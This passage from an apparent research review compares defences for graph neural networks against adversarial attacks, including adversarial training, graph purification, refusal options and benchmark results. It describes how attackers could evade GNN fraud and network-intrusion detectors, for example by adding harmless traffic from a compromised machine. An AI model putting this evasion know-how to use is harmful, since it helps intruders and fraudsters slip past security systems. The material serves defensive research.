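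The last two columns matter most for generated queries. Against PRADA and AdaptMisinfo, generated queries did at most four points worse than real ones, but the gap should have been much larger if the detectors found made-up graphs suspicious. The gap was about the same with GradRedir, which barely reduced copying, so the detectors gained nothing from the queries being generated. The attackers also did not try to adapt to the defences, and Zhao and colleagues leave defences that follow a sequence of queries, or compare several users, as an open problem. ATOM and ADAGE therefore still lack an independent test of this kind.

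### Why this says little about attacks that cause errors

A detector can be good enough to deter model copying but far too weak to prevent fraud. If a service refuses four out of five of a thief's queries at random, the thief can still get 300 answers by sending 1,500 queries instead of 300. Needing five times as many queries may be enough to make the theft pointless. A fraudster needs only one wrong answer about one account, so the same refusal rate would leave a one-in-five chance of success on the first attempt.

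ATOM and ADAGE also need a history of queries from one user, which a defence against adversarial graphs may not have. A fraudster who adds a few payments near one account may never query the model, since the bank runs it on its own graph. If the fraudster does query the service about that account, the queries stay within one community, where ADAGE's answers are almost exact.

A thief's query also doesn't need to be one that the model gets wrong, so there is no particular reason for scores that predict errors, such as AbstainGNN's, to be low on it. Some attacks, including one that Cheng and colleagues simulated, may be a partial exception. They favour nodes about which the model is unsure, because those answers reveal most about the border between classes. A confidence threshold would refuse many of these queries, but the thief would learn from each refusal that the node is near a border,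 and could train the copy to refuse there as well. None of these studies measures which effect is larger.

A fraudster with a good copy of the model can use it to test changes in private, including changes meant to get past the reject option, before touching the real graph. Preventing copies would make this harder but wouldn't prevent the attack, because in the single-edge test by Dai and colleagues, an attacker who saw only labels did about as much damage as one who had the whole model.

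## Experiments with defences that resist or repair instead of refusing

A reject option would matter less if a model could answer correctly on an attacked graph. Several recent defences aim for this, either by training the model on attacks or by repairing the graph. Their experiments don't test refusal, but the results give a standard for judging models that refuse.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

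In adversarial training, the model trains on attacked inputs, and the attacks change as the model does. For edits to node features, Mafi and colleagues write it as a search for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert \Delta X\rVert \le \delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(A,\, X+\Delta X),\ y\big)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the edit $\Delta X$ of size at most $\delta$ that causes the largest loss $\ell$. The owner solves the outer minimization by finding weights for which even the worst such edit does little harm.

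A two-class model with the score $w \cdot x$ shows the effect. The worst edit of size $\delta$ lowers the score of a positive example by $\delta\lVert w\rVert$. If $\lVert w\rVert = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, training treats a positive example with a score of 0.8 as if it scored −0.2, which is an error. Training therefore favours weights that classify examples correctly by a margin larger than $\delta\lVert w\rVert$.

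Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a GNN, so training approximates the solution with a search. A search of $k$ gradient steps makes each weight update take about $k$ times as much computation. Mafi and colleagues avoid the search by using their formula for the worst feature edit, but that formula doesn't cover edits to edges.

Edges are harder to optimise because an edge either exists or doesn't, so there is no gradient to follow. The usual solution is to give each possible edge change a probability, adjust the probabilities by gradient steps, and then sample graphs from them.

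### How fragile graph transformers are

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, applied this method to graph transformers, networks in which a node can draw information from every other node, not just its neighbours. Many of them get information about the edges through extra inputs, such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes. Path lengths are whole numbers, so the team replaced them with a smooth version that gives the same result on any real graph. For instance, an edge with a probability of 0.1 counts as ten steps long, so an unlikely edge hardly shortens any path.

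One test used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with six groups of nodes. One node in each group has a label, and the model has to assign each of the other nodes to a group. The table shows accuracy when the attacker could change 1% of the edges, or about 20 per graph. For the adaptive attacks, it shows accuracy under the strongest version tested.

| Model | Clean | Random changes | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack that can't touch labelled nodes |
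|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% | 62.9% |

Most of the adaptive changes involved the six labelled nodes, which are an obvious weak point in this task. Even without access to them, the attacker lowered accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points. Ordinary message-passing networks did worse than the transformers on CLUSTER at small budgets.

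Transformers ranked lower in a more realistic test on fake news. Each graph shows how a story spread on social media, with the story at the root and the users who shared it as the other nodes. The attacker keeps the existing shares and adds real users from other stories. With a budget of 10% of the edges, Graphormer's accuracy fell from 98% to 38% on celebrity news, and from 92% to about 67% on political news. SAN lost only about nine points on each. A plain GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers. These figures come from 50 graphs per dataset, so each graph accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

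In the same test, Foth and colleagues measured how similar each user was to the neighbouring users, a common check for injected nodes. No attacked graph scored below the range of the training graphs, so a model that refused only graphs below that range would have answered on all the attacked ones.

### What training on the attacks restored

Foth and colleagues then trained Graphormer and a GCN on node-injection attacks. Graphormer had been one of the least robust models, but this training made it much more robust on both news datasets. It clearly overtook the GCN, which gained little. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them.

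Graphormer probably gains more from the training than the GCN because it can learn how much attention to pay to each node. A GCN weights a neighbour by counting edges, so it can't learn to ignore a suspicious one. But the comparison covers only two models and one kind of attack, so other transformers may gain less, and the training may not help against rewired edges.

The training also takes a lot of computation. The team used a shortcut that processes each batch of graphs several times in a row and updates both the attack and the model's weights each time. Even so, the training needs at least $2B$ times as many runs of the model as usual, where $B$ is the number of graphs in a batch. For a batch of 32, that is at least 64 times as many, although each run handles one graph instead of the whole batch. Path lengths and similar inputs, which are normally computed only once, also have to be recomputed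 for every altered graph.

### Repair by purification

Adversarial training protects a model against attacks at test time. Purification, which removes suspected changes from a graph, developed mainly as a defence against poisoning, according to the survey by Jin and colleagues. Some purification methods, such as Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, clean the graph before training. Others, such as ProGNN, learn a cleaner graph together with the model's weights. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) criticises purification methods for failing to cover several types of attack at once.

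GPR-GAE, the method in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), is a separate network that cleans the graph at test time, before an ordinary GNN classifies it. It learns to do this without class labels. The next table gives accuracies on Cora for four classifiers that use GPR-GAE. The attacks are adaptive, and the last two columns show the mildest and the most damaging of six attack settings. "Self-trained" classifiers also learned from their own predictions on unlabelled nodes.

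| Classifier | Clean | Mildest attack | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, self-trained | 81.6% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| GAT | 76.0% | 71.8% | 59.9% |
| GPRGNN | 81.6% | 77.4% | 64.2% |
| APPNP, self-trained | 82.5% | 79.6% | 65.2% |

The mildest attack lowered these classifiers' accuracy by three or four points. The most damaging one lowered it by 16 to 21, leaving more than a third of the answers wrong, and the owner had no way to tell which. Large changes by the purifier might be a sign that a graph was attacked. An owner could refuse to answer in such cases, but the experiment doesn't include that option.

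### RGDM adds nodes and keeps the false edges

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves every edge of the attacked graph in place and adds artificial labelled nodes to outweigh the damage during training. A network first learns to represent the graph while ignoring edges that look unreliable. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step, then generates new nodes from these representations. The owner can train any GNN on the enlarged graph.

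The false edges therefore become a smaller share of the total. Citeseer has 3,668 edges in this kind of test, so an attacker allowed to change 25% of that number makes 917 changes. RGDM adds 785 edges, which lowers the share to 917 out of 4,453, or 20.6%. The team attributes this drop to the larger denominator, since no false edges are removed.

The main results are for the meta attack, a poisoning attack, at the same 25% rate. The table shows the accuracy of SG-GSR, an existing robust GNN, with and without RGDM. The adaptive attacker knows the generator, its rule for selecting edges and the final classifier, and can also change edges that touch the artificial nodes.

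| Graph | SG-GSR, fixed attack | With RGDM, fixed attack | SG-GSR, adaptive attack | With RGDM, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 76.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.7% | 75.3% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Polblogs | 87.8% | 88.8% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| Pubmed | 87.2% | 88.6% | 84.6% | 86.3% |

RGDM kept an advantage of about two to three points over SG-GSR when the attacker knew the defence. Part of this advantage may have little to do with attacks, since RGDM raised SG-GSR's accuracy by 2.6 points on a clean Pubmed graph, more than it did on the attacked one, perhaps because the classifier had more labelled nodes to learn from.

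An attacker who knew the defence did only two or three points better than the fixed attack, which is surprisingly little given the large losses that Mujkanovic and colleagues found for earlier defences. RGDM may be hard to attack, or the search may have missed better attacks. Wang and colleagues write that their tests "do not establish immunity to arbitrary adaptive attacks". Their theorem doesn't provide a certificate either, because it applies to a simple linear classifier on the generator's internal features, not to the GNN that makes the predictions.

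Artificial nodes can also lower accuracy. With an older generator that copies every edge pattern in its input, including the false ones, SG-GSR's accuracy on the attacked Cora graph fell from 77.8% to 75.6%. RGDM also takes time to set up. On one high-end graphics processor, training its first network took about two and a half hours for Pubmed and seven and a half for ogbn-arxiv.

### Defences under the same test conditions

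Each of these teams chose its own settings and methods to compare against. The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues standardises many of these choices. It covers more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences on six graphs. They tuned all models with the same procedure on clean data and averaged the results over five random splits with three runs each. Each experiment targeted 50 nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, including ten with the most neighbours and ten with the fewest.

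GNNGuard did best on the three citation networks where neighbours usually share a class. Test-time attacks limited to one change flipped 5% of its predictions on average, compared with about 28% for a plain GCN. GRAND came second. But Nettack still flipped 32% of the targets at test time, averaged over all defences and budgets, down from 49% without a defence. For poisoning attacks with Nettack, the defences reduced the success rate from 54% to 24%.

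On two networks where neighbours often differ in class, a defence called RUNG did best and held most test-time attacks to about 2%. On one of them, Chameleon, another defence, GNNGuard, deleted every edge in the graph. Its predictions then no longer depended on the edges, so no attack could change them, and the benchmark counted this as perfect robustness.

On Cora and Citeseer, properly tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings, while on Pubmed some were harder to attack. For one combination of attack and model, tuning changed the attack's success rate by 15 percentage points on average. A model that performed poorly in an earlier paper's comparison may therefore have done so because of its settings.

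The ranking of attacks also changed. Nettack was the strongest on the citation networks but the second weakest on the other two. As a sanity check, the team included a crude attack that picks edges using only node degrees and features. It was the weakest against undefended models on the citation networks, but it did the most damage in 19 of 45 test-time comparisons against defended models. Some defences may be tuned to the patterns of well-known attacks and handle a crude one worse.

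The benchmark leaves out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. GNNGuard's 5% was therefore measured against attackers who don't exploit its filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues included GNNGuard among the seven defences they retested with such adaptive attacks. GRAND's second place is somewhat more reassuring, because GRAND also kept an advantage in some of those tests.

### Random damage and unfamiliar graphs

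Graph models can also fail without an attacker. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve methods on 25 graphs against five problems: corrupted data, unfamiliar graphs, rare classes, unequal treatment of groups and unreliable explanations. It reports each problem separately because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Randomly deleting half of the edges lowered a graph attention network's accuracy by only 1.5 points on average. In the CLUSTER tests, an attacker who changed 1% of the edges lowered the transformers' accuracy by 22 to 35 points. The models and graphs differ, but the gap shows that resistance to random damage is a poor guide to resistance to attacks. Newer, pretrained models weren't consistently safer. Adding heavy noise to the features lowered the accuracy of one of them, OFA, by 12 points, and deleting edges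 lowered it by 6.

Unfamiliar molecules were harder for the models. On BACE, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they block a certain enzyme, Guo and colleagues compared a random split with one in which the test molecules have core structures that never occur in training. The best of ten models separated active from inactive molecules with an AUC of 0.85 on the random split, but none got above 0.67 on unfamiliar structures, and a GCN got 0.52. There is nothing to repair in these molecules, so refusal is a more natural response. However, the team didn't test confidence scores or adaptive attacks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the models would refuse when they should.

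### Network intrusion detection

In some applications, the rules of the system limit what an attacker can change. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) studies detectors that look for malicious traffic inside a company's computer network. The nodes are network addresses, and each edge is a flow, which records the duration, size and other statistics of one communication. The GNN labels each flow as benign or malicious.

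The attacker has taken over a computer inside the network and wants its malicious traffic to go unnoticed. The attacker can't edit the graph directly, has no access to the training data and never sees the detector's output. What the attacker can do is create real traffic, in three ways:

- start harmless communications from the compromised computer to random others;
- start additional malicious communications from it;
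- bring new devices into the traffic.

All three add to the graph, and none lets the attacker delete other people's flows or rewrite their statistics. Many attacks on citation networks allow equivalent changes.

The defence is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it skips the inner search for worst-case attacks. The detector first trains on clean traffic for 100 passes. It then trains for another 100 passes on data that also includes copies of benign flows, with both endpoints changed to addresses that have very few connections. The number of copies grows in stages. Each copy keeps the original flow's statistics, so it still describes plausible traffic. The team chose poorly connected addresses because they are the most vulnerable.

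The tests used two public datasets covering 13 types of malicious traffic, with a separate detector for each type. Adding harmless communications reduced detection the most. Under this attack, hardening helped most with a botnet called Menti, where the ordinary detector caught 2.7% of the malicious flows on average and the hardened one caught 92.6%. These averages must exclude unattacked traffic, since both detectors caught everything there. The gains were also substantial for four other types, but no hardened detector caught every malicious flow under attack.

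The other attacks were weaker. Adding malicious flows helped the attacker at first, but beyond a certain number it often made detection easier, because many malicious flows form a recognisable pattern. Adding new devices made a difference only when the attacker added more than 100.

On clean traffic, the hardened detectors did about as well as the originals. The average F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on the other dataset. But the precision figures imply about a third more false alarms on CTU-13, because the detector for one botnet, Virut, became less precise. The increase is hardly noticeable in this data, which has ten benign flows for every malicious one, but analysts would notice it more in a real network, where attacks are rarer.

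The attacks came from earlier work, and the most damaging one closely resembles the altered flows in the training data. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to its examples. They tested their detectors on recorded traffic, not a live network, and the detectors always answer. The experiments with NCwR and AbstainGNN used benchmark data, so they provide no evidence about refusal in deployed systems that detect fraud or malware or analyse molecules.

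### Costs and benefits compared with refusing

Refusing loses some right answers on clean data, about 37 per 1,000 papers for NCwR-Cov at 90% coverage on Cora. Resisting and repairing don't have to reduce performance on clean graphs, where RGDM and the hardened intrusion detectors improved slightly on most measures. Still, adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy in other settings, and GNNGuard's behaviour on Chameleon shows that a repair rule can discard all the information in the edges.

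Refusing usually takes the least computation. A confidence threshold needs no new training, and AbstainGNN adds only a small second network. A purifier like GPR-GAE is an extra model that must process the graph before each classification. Adversarial training does most of its extra computation before deployment, which suits a service that has to answer quickly.

An attacker who wants to suppress an answer can often easily force a refusal, but can't succeed against a model that always answers correctly. In the benchmark, one change flipped 28% of a GCN's predictions on the citation networks and 5% of GNNGuard's. To match that 5%, a reject option added to the GCN would have to catch more than four out of five of the flipped predictions, and it would leave those nodes without a label, while GNNGuard labels most of them correctly.

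Refusal can be more useful when an attack is too strong for a defence to resist or repair. A model that always answers will then give wrong answers that help the attacker, without warning its owner. With Graphormer at 38% accuracy, a news site would be better off sending every story to a person. A reject option could do that if its score detected the problem.

### Combining repair with refusal

AuditVotes, the certificate method by Lai and colleagues, comes close to combining repair with refusal. It repairs and filters noisy copies of the input, but the filter never refuses the input itself.

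The small example from the first section shows what a fuller combination could do. A node has a score of 1 and two neighbours with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the right answer is positive. Suppose a model computes the average with and without repair, where repair deletes edges between nodes whose scores differ by more than 1. The model answers only if both averages have the same sign.

| Attack | Average without repair | Average with repair | Combined model |
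|---|---|---|---|
| Two false neighbours with scores of −1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | right |
| Five such neighbours | −0.325 | 0.8 | refuses |
| Node's own score changed to −1 | 0.13 | −1 | refuses |
| Own score changed and one false neighbour | −0.15 | −1 | wrong |

Against five false neighbours, the combined model does not give the right answer that repair alone would have given, but it avoids repair's error when the node's own score changes. It is no safer than the plain average against an attacker who makes both kinds of change. The two calculations use the same scores and edges, so this attacker can make them agree on the wrong answer with just two edits, by turning both results negative.
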